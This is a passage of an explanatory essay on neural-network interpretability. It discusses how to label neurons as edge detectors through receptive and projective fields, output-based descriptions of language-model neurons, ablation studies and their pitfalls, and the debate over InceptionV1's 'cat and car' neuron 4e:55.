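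Most of the hidden neurons had oriented receptive fields, much like those of simple cells. Their outgoing weights showed what they contributed to the output. Each hidden neuron had only 24 of these weights, and the researchers had decided in advance what every output neuron represented, so they could read a neuron's whole projective field from a small grid. Here is a simplified grid with four outputs and invented weights.

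| Output neuron | Weight from hidden neuron A | Weight from hidden neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, curving most from top to bottom | +2 | +2 |
| Convex, curving most from side to side | −2 | +2 |
| Concave, curving most from top to bottom | +2 | −2 |
| Concave, curving most from side to side | −2 | −2 |

When neuron A fires, it shifts the network's estimate of the direction in which the surface curves most, but doesn't affect whether the network treats the surface as a dome or a bowl. Neuron B shifts the estimate towards a dome when it fires, without affecting the estimate of that direction. Both could have oriented receptive fields, and a researcher who saw only those fields might call both neurons edge detectors.

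The trained network had neurons of both types. A few others had circular receptive fields and distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller, apparently providing information about the ratio between the two. The same three types appeared every time Sejnowski and Lehky trained the network from new random weights. Some hidden neurons had irregular receptive fields and may have carried information only in combination with others.

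An edge filter can be useful even on a smooth picture with no edges. For example, it can distinguish a dome from a bowl by their shading. If light comes from above, the dome is brighter at the top and the bowl is brighter at the bottom. From top to bottom, the dome might have brightness values of 8 6 5 4 2 and the bowl 2 4 5 6 8. The filter (+1, 0, −1), centred on the middle value, gives 6 − 4 = 2 for the dome and 4 − 6 = −2 for the bowl, and ReLU turns the −2 into 0. Light from below would reverse these results. Sejnowski and Lehky avoided this ambiguity by always lighting their surfaces from above. Their network was more elaborate than this example, since its inputs already compared each point with its surroundings.

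Sejnowski and Lehky also tested the output neurons with bars of light that varied in position, orientation, width and length. Every output neuron had a tuning curve for orientation. It responded evenly to its best bar anywhere in the receptive field, because it combined hidden neurons that preferred the same orientation but had their exciting and inhibiting regions in different places. Bars that were too long strongly inhibited it. Some complex cells in visual cortex behave the same way. The researchers had defined the output neurons as reporting curvature, but a physiologist who had only the results with bars would probably have called them bar detectors.

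People may call neurons an "edge detector" because they respond to edges or because the network uses them to find edges. In this example, the first could be true without the second. The hidden neurons' reliability for the label "edge" is zero on the training pictures, which contain no edges. On ordinary photographs, the same neurons might fire mainly at edges, and the edges would cause the firing. But the network would still convert that firing into an estimate of curvature, its only kind of output.

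### What the experiment says about the brain

Lehky and Sejnowski used a neural network to show that neurons with edge-like receptive fields can serve a purpose other than detecting edges. This is an argument against inferring edge detection from receptive fields, but it is much weaker evidence that real cells recover shape from shading. Lehky and Sejnowski chose the network's inputs and outputs themselves, and in 1987 nobody had demonstrated cells in the cortex that respond specifically to curvature. The network received one small patch at a time, which they compared to "viewing the world through a long narrow tube". They assumed that a surface's two curvatures have the same sign, which rules out saddle shapes. They also expected their network to be only a small part of any real system, since people use outlines as well as shading to judge shape.

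The object-recognition networks and sparse coding models described earlier also develop oriented filters resembling those of cortical cells, so the shape of the receptive fields is no better evidence for shading than for edge detection.

Sejnowski and Lehky also noted that object boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex respond best to bars and edges. The same cells respond more weakly to texture and to gradual changes in brightness, and they asked whether these weaker responses might carry useful information. We can't conclude much from the rarity of boundaries, because a system that looks for edges at every position and orientation needs many cells even if few fire at once. The suggestion about weak responses is easier to test, and Sejnowski and Lehky proposed doing so by showing cortical cells the kind of shaded surfaces they had used to train the network.

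### Following an edge neuron through InceptionV1

Nobody decided in advance what InceptionV1's hidden neurons should stand for, so researchers have to work out an early neuron's projective field from the neurons it feeds. To find the most important ones, they can rank the neurons in the next layer by the overall strength of the connection:

strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here the w's are all the weights between the two neurons, one for each position in the filter. The ranking is only a way to decide where to look. In a 5 by 5 filter, a single nonzero weight of 1 gives a strength of 1, and so do 25 weights of 0.2. The strength also doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, so a neuron that the edge neuron inhibits can rank as high as one it excites.

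Later neurons can use the same edge signal in different ways, depending on how their weights are arranged. Suppose a vertical-edge neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, each with a 3 by 3 filter and no bias. The "contour" neuron has weights of +1 in the middle column and −1 everywhere else, while the "roughness" neuron has weights of +1 in all nine positions.

| Where the edge neuron gives 10 | Contour neuron | Roughness neuron |
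|---|---|---|
| In the middle column only, as for one long edge | 30 | 30 |
| In the four corners, as for scattered specks | 0 | 40 |
| In all nine places, as for closely spaced railings | 0 | 90 |

The contour neuron fires only when an edge appears alone. The roughness neuron responds more strongly to more edges, so it responds least to a lone edge, the pattern that best fits the word "edge". Because the edge neuron feeds both, its projective field doesn't identify a single use for it.

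Layer 3b of InceptionV1 contains a group of boundary detectors, which researchers identified in 2020 when they sorted the network's early neurons. The connections from the layer below show that these neurons combine several cues, although their synthesized images and top photographs make them look like ordinary edge or curve neurons. The input from high-low frequency neurons may be the most important cue. The boundary detectors respond to a change in texture or colour, mostly regardless of which side has the fine texture or which side has which colour.

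Suppose a boundary neuron has a bias of −15. It receives input from a brightness-edge neuron and a colour-contrast neuron, each with a weight of 1, and from two high-low frequency neurons, each with a weight of 2. One high-low frequency neuron responds to fine texture on the left, and the other to fine texture on the right. Each input neuron outputs 10 when its cue is present.

| Scene | Brightness edge | Colour change | Texture change, either direction | Boundary neuron |
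|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on a lawn | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey cat in front of a smooth grey wall | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Smooth red ball on a smooth grey table | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Brown dog in front of a blurred lawn | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

The neuron doesn't respond to the shadow, which has a sharp brightness edge. It does respond to the cat, whose outline has hardly any brightness edge, and it responds most strongly to the dog, whose outline has a brightness edge as well as the other cues. Photographs like the one of the dog would make up most of the neuron's top images, so someone looking through them could reasonably label the neuron "edge".

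A brightness-edge neuron may therefore matter to later layers mainly as one clue to where an object ends. The researchers who described the boundary detectors suggested seeing them as the "goal" of the high-low frequency neurons, because training produces a neuron only if it is useful to later layers. This is a reasonable way to look for a neuron's purpose, but the neuron may have others. Line and curve neurons also build on early edge signals, and they contribute to detectors for eyes, circles and spirals.

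The label "triangle detector" sounds more specific than the way later layers use these neurons. Triangle detectors are in layer 3a, where they combine lines and shifted lines from the layer below. Later layers often seem to use them and other angle neurons as detectors of several edges at once, or to combine them with many other neurons to find convex boundaries.

One possible reason is that complete triangles are rare. Suppose that a triangle neuron has an activation of 60 for a full triangle and 30 for a corner with two sides, and that 1,000 crops include one triangle and 100 corners. The corners then produce 3,000 units of activation in total, and the triangle produces 60. Later layers would learn to use the neuron mainly to detect corners, even though its top image would still be a triangle.

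The researchers identified these uses by inspecting connections but did not report how often each occurs. They also spent very unequal amounts of time on different neurons, only a few minutes on some. The boundary neurons' inputs are strong evidence against a plain edge label because the texture and colour cues are visible in the weights. The claim about triangles depends more on how the researchers interpreted the neurons that come next, and those labels could also be wrong.

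### Naming a neuron by what it adds

Recent work on language models has made much more of outputs. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its layers share a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from the list and adds to it. A neuron's addition is

contribution = a · w

where a is the neuron's activation and w is a vector that stays the same in every context. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", with the context determining how much of w the neuron adds. At the end, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can ask which words a neuron's vector makes more likely, so the output comes with a ready-made set of names.

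The clearest example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. It fires and adds "John" on two prompts that seem unrelated, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that an automatically written description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John.

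A neuron's effect on the output depends on the sign of its activation. In this kind of model, the activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and it can be negative. Neuron 2760's gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of w. If w lowers the score for "John" by 0.5 and the activation is −6, the neuron raises the score by 3. Someone who read w without checking the activation's sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

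Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron would count towards this figure if it added both "John" and "violin" to the same prediction, but not if it added "John" in two unrelated contexts. The estimate does not measure how many different inputs a neuron responds to, and researchers still disagree about what such results imply for polysemantic neurons. But it suggests that a neuron that looks incoherent from its inputs may be much easier to name from its output.

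They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to a different layer. The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also examined how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

These findings depend partly on how the researchers turn a vector into words. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the middle of the model affects what comes later. It averages this effect over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups the activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. Noise could make a neuron's output look less coherent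 than it is. The lens could also miss a second concept if no single token expresses it, which would make the 1 percent estimate too low.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared three ways to describe neurons and other components of language models. The input-based method, MaxAct, uses the texts that activate a component most. The two output-based methods are VocabProj, which converts the component's output vector into scores for words with a single matrix multiplication, and TokenChange, which stimulates the component and records which words become more likely. MaxAct was usually better at predicting which inputs activate a component, but generally worse at capturing the component's effect on what the model writes. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and sometimes the two had to be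 combined to make sense of a component.

### Two kinds of green

Even the words a component promotes can be misleading, because most components act on the output through later ones. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example that resembles the shading network. They studied two features, A and B, which are directions that a separately trained model finds in a language model's activations. Both had similar top examples, mostly computer code about the colour green, and both directly promoted words for green. When asked for the colour of grass, the language model answered "Green". Suppressing A made no difference, but suppressing B changed the answer to "Red".

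Their connections explained the difference. Feature A mainly fed features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Feature B fed features for colour names in several languages, including one for saying "green". Goel and colleagues therefore predicted that A would matter for a question about hex codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

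They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. The language model Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means Opus always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
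|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top examples, the rankings were barely better than chance, partly because the groups were deliberately made up of features that looked alike. Information about later features helped more than the promoted words did, but the best score is still closer to chance than to perfect. There were only ten groups, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. The two green features are more persuasive than the averages because the connections led to a new prediction that turned out to be correct.

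Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, apply similar reasoning to neurons in a language model. They describe what a neuron computes before considering whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and group similar patterns of connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

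### What carries over to edge neurons

An InceptionV1 neuron also has fixed outgoing weights. The filter (−1, 0, +1) has a peak activation of 10 for a step, a ramp and a thin line, so at that peak it contributes the same amount to the next layer in all three cases. If later neurons don't use other positions or other neurons to tell the three apart, "change in brightness" describes the signal better than "edge".

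The same contribution can still have different effects. In the boundary example, the brightness edge adds 10 to the boundary neuron's pre-activation when present. For the dog, this raises the neuron's activation from 15 to 25. For the shadow, it raises the pre-activation from −15 to −5, so the activation stays at zero. A list of weights would not show this difference, which is why the modes found by Tigges and colleagues depend on how neurons interact in particular contexts.

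Other parts of the language-model work don't transfer so easily. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so a researcher cannot assume that a neuron's output would keep its meaning in another layer. ReLU also rules out negative activations, so no neuron can work in reverse as the "John" neuron does. Most importantly, there is no ready-made vocabulary for describing the output of an early vision neuron. The final layer has 1,000 named categories, but an edge neuron probably affects nearly all of them a little, so listing the ones it slightly favours, such as zebras and radiators, would describe it poorly. The researcher has to describe its output in terms of nearby neurons that somebody has already labelled. Lehky and Sejnowski avoided this problem because their hidden neurons fed directly into outputs whose meaning they had chosen.

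It is also uncertain which activations affect later layers most. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their language model had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3 percent. But Oikarinen and Weng found that in an image classifier, a neuron's highest activations accounted for very little of its total effect. The two studies measured influence differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, it would be risky to judge how later layers use an edge neuron only from the pictures that activate it most, since most of its effect may come from other pictures.

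Following a neuron's output is much harder in a brain, and new labels still come mainly from inputs. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes visual neurons in monkeys by having a language model summarise captions of the images that strongly activate each one. One neuron is described as responding to a dark object on a pale background. Such a cell might help find outlines, judge the colour of a surface or recognise the object, and we can't tell which from the captions.

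In an artificial network, the researcher can at least make the list of targets more informative. Goel and colleagues rank connections by how often the two components are active together as well as by weight, and a simple version would work for edge neurons. Suppose a vertical-edge neuron has a weight of 3 to a lettering neuron and a weight of 1 to a boundary neuron. In 1,000 crops, it fires with the lettering neuron twice and with the boundary neuron 200 times. Multiplying each weight by the number of shared firings gives 6 for lettering and 200 for boundaries, so the boundary neuron is the more important target on these crops, although its weight is a third as large.

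The researcher can then repeat this for every neuron in the supposed edge group. If most of them mainly feed neurons for lines, curves and boundaries, later layers are using the group for outlines, and "edge detector" fairly describes its use. Any that mainly feed neurons for fur or roughness are better described as contributing to texture, even if their top crops look exactly like the others'.

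## Switching neurons off

A strong connection from an edge neuron to a boundary neuron shows where the edge signal goes, but not whether the network depends on it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means switching the edge neuron off and seeing what the network then gets wrong. Ablation tests the claim about use from the opening section, whereas the causal evidence in *Curve Detectors* concerns what activates the neurons.

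If a network relies on a group of neurons for edge information, removing the group should damage whatever depends on edges and leave the rest intact. If the network instead fails at everything, the removal may have caused general damage. Olah describes a suitably narrow effect in InceptionV1, which misclassified animals facing right without its detector for right-facing heads and necks. He gives no figures, so it isn't clear how often this happened or how well the network still recognised animals facing left.

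### Zero, average or a single weight

Researchers can remove a neuron's contribution to later layers in several ways. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0 at every position in every picture. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average, so later neurons receive a typical amount that no longer depends on the picture. Researchers can also set one weight to 0 to cut a single connection without affecting the neuron's others, which would show whether an edge neuron matters to boundary neurons in particular.

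Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation in networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that many neurons output zero most of the time. If an edge neuron outputs 10 at 5 percent of positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes nothing at 95 percent of positions, while setting it to 0.5 signals a faint edge at all of them, even where the image is blank. For a neuron that outputs 9 or 10 nearly everywhere, mean ablation would disturb the network less. In language models too, the set of components that a model needs for a task usually comes out smaller with zero ablation than with mean ablation, according to *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*.

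### What to compare the damage with

Removing any twelve neurons may do some harm, so the damage from removing twelve edge neurons should be compared with the damage from removing twelve other neurons in the same layer. The other neurons should be chosen at random from those about as active as the edge neurons, and the comparison should be repeated with many random choices. Without matching for activity, edge neurons with an average activation of 40 might be compared with neurons that average 5, and removing the edge neurons would take away eight times as much activity.

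Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, showed how much a neuron's activity can affect the result of removing it. For each of 50 ImageNet categories, they sorted the neurons in each layer of AlexNet by how much more they responded to that category than to others. They split each layer's list into four equal bands, then split each band by average activation into four equal groups, which gave 16 groups. They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct category fell in the network's ranking.

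Removing the most selective and most active group usually did far more damage than removing neighbouring groups. For bookcases, removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct label's rank by nearly 300 places. Removing neurons that were just as selective but less active often made little difference. Three other networks showed the same peak in damage, though in two of them removing other groups mattered as well. If a comparison ignores activity, edge neurons could therefore seem important merely because they fire a lot.

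### Cat neurons and confusing neurons

Morcos and his co-authors wanted to know whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret are also the ones a network needs most. They measured how strongly each neuron favours one category:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the neuron's average activation for the category it responds to most, and m₂ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 30 for cats and 10 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that fires only for cats scores 1. They then switched neurons off in three networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, and measured how much each network's error on test pictures rose.

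A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where less selective neurons tended to matter more. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones, and concluded that researchers must look beyond the neurons that are easiest to interpret.

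An edge neuron might average 12 for huskies and 10 for all other categories, which gives a selectivity of 2 / 22, or 0.09. By this measure it is one of the confusing neurons, even though its label is simple. Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers, and in all three networks, removing early neurons did more damage than removing later ones. We would expect this if early neurons supply edges and other simple features to every category. But Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity for features such as edges, and they say that their conclusions may not extend to it.

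Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing one neuron hardly changes a network's overall accuracy, but argued that it can greatly reduce accuracy for particular categories. When they removed a neuron that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, while accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so the two findings are compatible.

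In the last convolutional layer, switching off a single neuron lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one category for more than half of the neurons. Each category had only 200 test pictures, so the largest of a neuron's 365 drops will look large partly by chance. A control by Zhou and his co-authors helps with this. They mixed the layer's activations with a random rotation, set one of the mixed values to zero, and reversed the rotation exactly. This removes a random mixture of neurons instead of a single one. The largest drops were smaller for these mixtures, so the damage is more concentrated in single neurons than chance would explain.

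They also found that deleting more selective neurons tended to cause larger drops in performance on the category most affected. Selectivity therefore helps predict damage to individual categories, though it fails to predict overall damage. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting selective neurons harmed performance on the category they preferred but improved it on the others, so these gains can cancel the loss in the overall figure.

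For edges, the corresponding step is to break the results down by kind of picture. ImageNet's categories are a poor way to do this because nearly all of them contain edges in every orientation. Even if the network needed a group of vertical-edge neurons to recognise fence posts and drainpipes, switching the group off might not affect any one category much more than the others.

### Ski resorts, trees and doors

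In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied groups of neurons in VGG-16, another network trained on the 365 kinds of place. They switched off the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much switching each one off reduced the network's accuracy at recognising ski resorts. To avoid picking neurons that mattered only by luck, they used training pictures for the ranking and different pictures to measure the effect of removing groups. The network had to choose between "ski resort" and "something else", so guessing would be right half the time.

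| Neurons removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 neurons, the network could barely tell ski resorts from other places, but its overall accuracy was nearly unchanged. With only those 20, it recognised ski resorts almost as well as the intact network did. Results for the other categories were similar on average. Removing just the top four neurons lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0 percent, and Feucht and Bau report that removing the single "snow" neuron lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 percent.

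Network Dissection had labelled the top four as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which suit a ski resort. This supports the labels less than it seems to, because the researchers chose the neurons by how much damage switching them off caused, and read the labels afterwards. Trees and houses would have seemed to suit a village just as well. A stricter test would use a neuron's label to predict the damage before switching the neuron off.

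Bau and his co-authors switched off neurons in a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case of churches. A neuron in a generator fires before the picture exists, so it may help to draw trees but can't detect them. They picked the 20 neurons in one layer whose activity best matched the position of trees in the finished pictures, and set their activity to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them.

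They also switched neurons on, forcing 20 "door" neurons to a high activation at a chosen spot. This produced a door there if the spot was on a building, especially over an existing window, and the door's size and style suited the building. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

These edits are among the best evidence for labels in the ablation literature, because the neurons were labelled before the edits and the results are visible. They also show the limits of the labels. Switching off the 20 best tree neurons left nearly half of the tree area, so other neurons must help produce trees too. A door neuron doesn't simply mean "door here", since its effect depends on the activity around it. A separate network identified the tree and door pixels, so the exact percentages depend on its classifications.

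The same two-way test would work for an edge neuron in a classifier. A researcher could switch the neuron on at positions along a line across a patch of plain sky and see whether boundary neurons in later layers respond as they do to a drawn edge.

### Training a network without selective neurons

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether a network needs to develop category-selective neurons in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

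loss = classification error − α · average selectivity

Selectivity is essentially the measure from the 2018 study, averaged over neurons and layers. A negative α penalizes selective neurons and a positive α rewards them.

| Network and pictures | Change in selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 down to 0.22 | Rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 down to 0.12 | No significant change |
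| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Falls by about 2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Raised, with α = 5 | Falls to about 25% |

The penalty applies only to individual neurons, so a network might pass this test by shifting its selectivity into combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not just shifted their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

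The experiment is good evidence that a network can classify pictures without many neurons devoted to single categories. It doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective neurons, because a network trained to have few of them may learn to classify pictures in a different way. The penalty also has little effect on edge detection, since an edge neuron that responds equally to every category already scores close to 0.

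### Removing edge-like filters

Experiments on orientation are more relevant to edges. Leavitt and Morcos report that Ukita, in 2018, compared neurons in convolutional networks by how strongly they preferred one orientation. Switching off the highly orientation-selective neurons hurt classification more than switching off neurons with weak preferences. Networks with more orientation-selective neurons also tended to do better on new pictures. Oriented filters therefore seem to matter for classification, while category-selective neurons may not. However, filters for edges, lines and stripes all prefer an orientation, so these results don't show which of the three the networks needed.

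*Object recognition in primates* describes a related test on a model of V1 simple cells, with filters tuned to four ranges of stripe width. A classifier used the filters' outputs to tell faces from other objects. The researchers removed one or more ranges and refitted the classifier. Losing any one range made very little difference, and the two finest ranges alone did essentially as well as all four. Because the classifier was refitted, the test measures whether the remaining filters contain enough information, not how much the original classifier relied on the removed ones.

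Researchers can also replace filters instead of switching them off. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) replaced ordinary learned filters with filters restricted to Gabor patterns. Accuracy on several image datasets stayed close to that of ordinary networks and was sometimes higher. Filters of this form are therefore good enough for the task, even if ordinary filters also detect other things. But Gabor patterns include line filters as well as edge filters, and the restricted networks also learned blobs.

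A more recent approach leaves the network intact and removes information from the images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one kind of visual cue at a time and measured the effect on classification. It found that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to local shape and, contrary to an influential earlier study, are not inherently biased towards texture. Newer training methods reduced this sensitivity, and networks for medical or satellite images depended on different cues. Local shape presumably includes many edges, so the result supports the idea that edge information matters. However, this method can't show which neurons carry that information, and removing edges from a photograph may also remove lines, corners and fine texture.

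### Why the damage is hard to interpret

If removing a neuron doesn't impair the network, other neurons may be serving the same function. Suppose a boundary neuron has a bias of −8 and receives input from two identical edge neurons, each with a weight of 1. When both edge neurons output 10, the boundary neuron's activation is 12. If one is removed, the activation falls to 2, so the boundary neuron still fires. It goes silent only if both are removed. Testing the edge neurons separately would therefore suggest that neither matters much. The butterfly neuron in AlexNet is a natural example, since the network recognised some monarchs even when that neuron was silent.

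Removing neurons in increasingly large groups helps expose such backups. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, could lose about that share with little harm. They suggest that such a network may keep just enough copies of its information to withstand the loss. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that a network's performance could be restored to within 4 percentage points of its original level after about 80 percent of the filters in its most important layers were removed. A neuron's label can therefore be correct even if the network performs well without that neuron.

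Switching off a neuron doesn't confirm its label either. If the "bed" neuron really responded to pillows, or to rumpled white cloth, removing it would still reduce accuracy for bedrooms. We would expect roughly the same failures under all three labels, because beds, pillows and rumpled white cloth appear in the same photographs. Similarly, removing a neuron for oriented contrast would hurt the recognition of fences as much as removing one for edges, so a researcher couldn't tell from accuracy alone which it was.

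Ablating a neuron can also make neurons in later layers fire wrongly, because training set their weights with that neuron in place. Suppose a fur neuron receives input from a fine-detail neuron with a weight of 1 and from an edge neuron with a weight of −2. At a fence, both inputs are 10, so the weighted sum is −10 and the fur neuron stays silent. Without the edge neuron, the sum is 10 and the fur neuron fires. If the network then classifies the fence as a sheepdog, the false fur signal is part of the cause, along with the loss of edge information.

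The same effect can improve a network's performance. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes cutting connections that contribute little to one category. The score for how well the remaining circuit did the category's original job often peaked above that of the whole network, at a median of 188 percent, with a median of 13.3 percent of connections left. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. Removing connections can remove interference as well as information, so an improvement after ablation doesn't prove that the missing part was useless.

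Retraining the network after the ablation would let later layers adjust to the missing neurons, but it would also let other neurons take over what the missing ones did. Bau and colleagues did not retrain, so their figures show what the existing network depends on. Either choice is reasonable as long as the researcher makes clear what the test measures.

### A prediction that could fail

A researcher could defend almost any label by explaining the result afterwards, saying that the neurons matter if the damage is large or that other neurons compensated if it is small. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single neurons relies too much on intuition and has sometimes produced only the illusion of progress. They accept intuition as a starting point, but want researchers to turn it into a clear hypothesis that an experiment could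 prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this standard and finds that causal methods come closer to meeting it than others, though many of their hypotheses are only weakly or moderately falsifiable. A testable claim about what causes a network's failures would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

For the twelve supposed vertical-edge neurons from the section on drawn stimuli, the prediction could concern orientation. Removing them should hurt the recognition of upright fences and columns, and should do much less harm when the same photographs lie on their sides. Removing a group of horizontal-edge neurons should do the reverse. The horizontal group is a better control here than random neurons, because in an early layer a random choice will probably include some vertical-edge neurons. If the label is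 right, the accuracies might look like this:

| Neurons removed | Upright fences and columns | The same pictures turned sideways |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| Twelve vertical-edge neurons | 50% | 55% |
| Twelve horizontal-edge neurons | 74% | 35% |

The network learned from upright pictures and starts out worse on sideways ones, so the researcher should compare how far the score drops on each set. Switching off the vertical group lowers the score by 30 points on upright pictures and 5 on sideways ones, while switching off the horizontal group lowers it by 6 and 25. General damage to the network could not easily produce this pattern. If switching off each group lowered the score equally on both sets, that would count against the claim that the network uses the groups for different orientations. The researcher should have decided in advance how large a difference to require.

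Even the crossed pattern would fit a group of line neurons as well as a group of edge neurons, because fence posts have both lines and edges. It could support the label "edge" only if the neurons had already responded more strongly to drawn steps than to drawn lines.

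## Neurons with several jobs and groups drawn by hand

If a researcher removes twelve "vertical-edge" neurons and treats the result as a fact about vertical edges, they assume that each neuron only detects vertical edges. They also assume that the twelve form a group for a better reason than that someone grouped them by hand. The debate over the first assumption has centred on one neuron in InceptionV1, 4e:55.

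### The cat and car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 is number 55 in layer 4e, well past the early layers that contain edge and curve neurons. In 2017 *Feature Visualization* presented images of cats, foxes and cars, all synthesized to activate this neuron with the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called such neurons strange mixtures of ideas, and took them as a hint that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

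Three years later, Olah and colleagues gave a slightly different list in *Zoom In*: cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They wrote that the synthesized images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and "not some subtle shared feature". The neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity, which they defined as responding to several unrelated things. Showing that the things are unrelated is the hard part, because nobody can list every property that cats and cars might share.

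In October 2026 Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In*, said that the standard vision examples of polysemanticity were errors. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Leiphone journalist 高 (2026) describes the new reading of 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a jet of flame, the nose of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels push its pre-activation below zero. ReLU sets these negative values to zero before they reach later layers, but they help researchers, as the pre-activations of curve neuron 3b:379 did.

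Cammarata's team reached this reading by adjusting the constraints on the synthesized image so that it excited the neuron in the way real photographs do, and by looking at what inhibited the neuron most. On the team's account, the older images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, which led the optimization to add whiskers and fur as it increased the neuron's activation.

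That explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument from cause. Except for what the restraints add, details appear in a synthesized image because they raise the activation. If whiskers also raise it in photographs, the V shape is only part of what activates the neuron. If they raise it only in synthesized images, at activations that no photograph reaches, the V label still holds. A researcher could test this by erasing the whiskers from a photograph of a cat, leaving the outline of its face unchanged, and checking whether the activation falls.

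The two labels also disagree about other pictures, so drawings and chosen photographs could separate them.

| Picture | Expected if the neuron detects cat faces and car fronts | Expected if it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with a pointed face | Strong response | Strong response |
| Cat with a round face | Strong response | Little or none |
| Van with a flat, square front | Strong response | Little or none |
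| Ice-cream cone | Little or none | Strong response |
| Plain drawn V | Little or none | Strong response |

If most of the neuron's top photographs resemble the first row, both labels will look right. The flame and the fireboat support the V label, since neither is an animal or a car. But we can't tell from a few striking examples what share of the neuron's activation comes from V shapes, or how many V shapes don't activate it. Shirt collars, funnels and forked branches are common in photographs. If the neuron doesn't respond to most of them, "V shapes" is too broad a label, just as "cats and cars" was too narrow. The new label also has to account for the furry legs on the 2020 list.

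### Superposition

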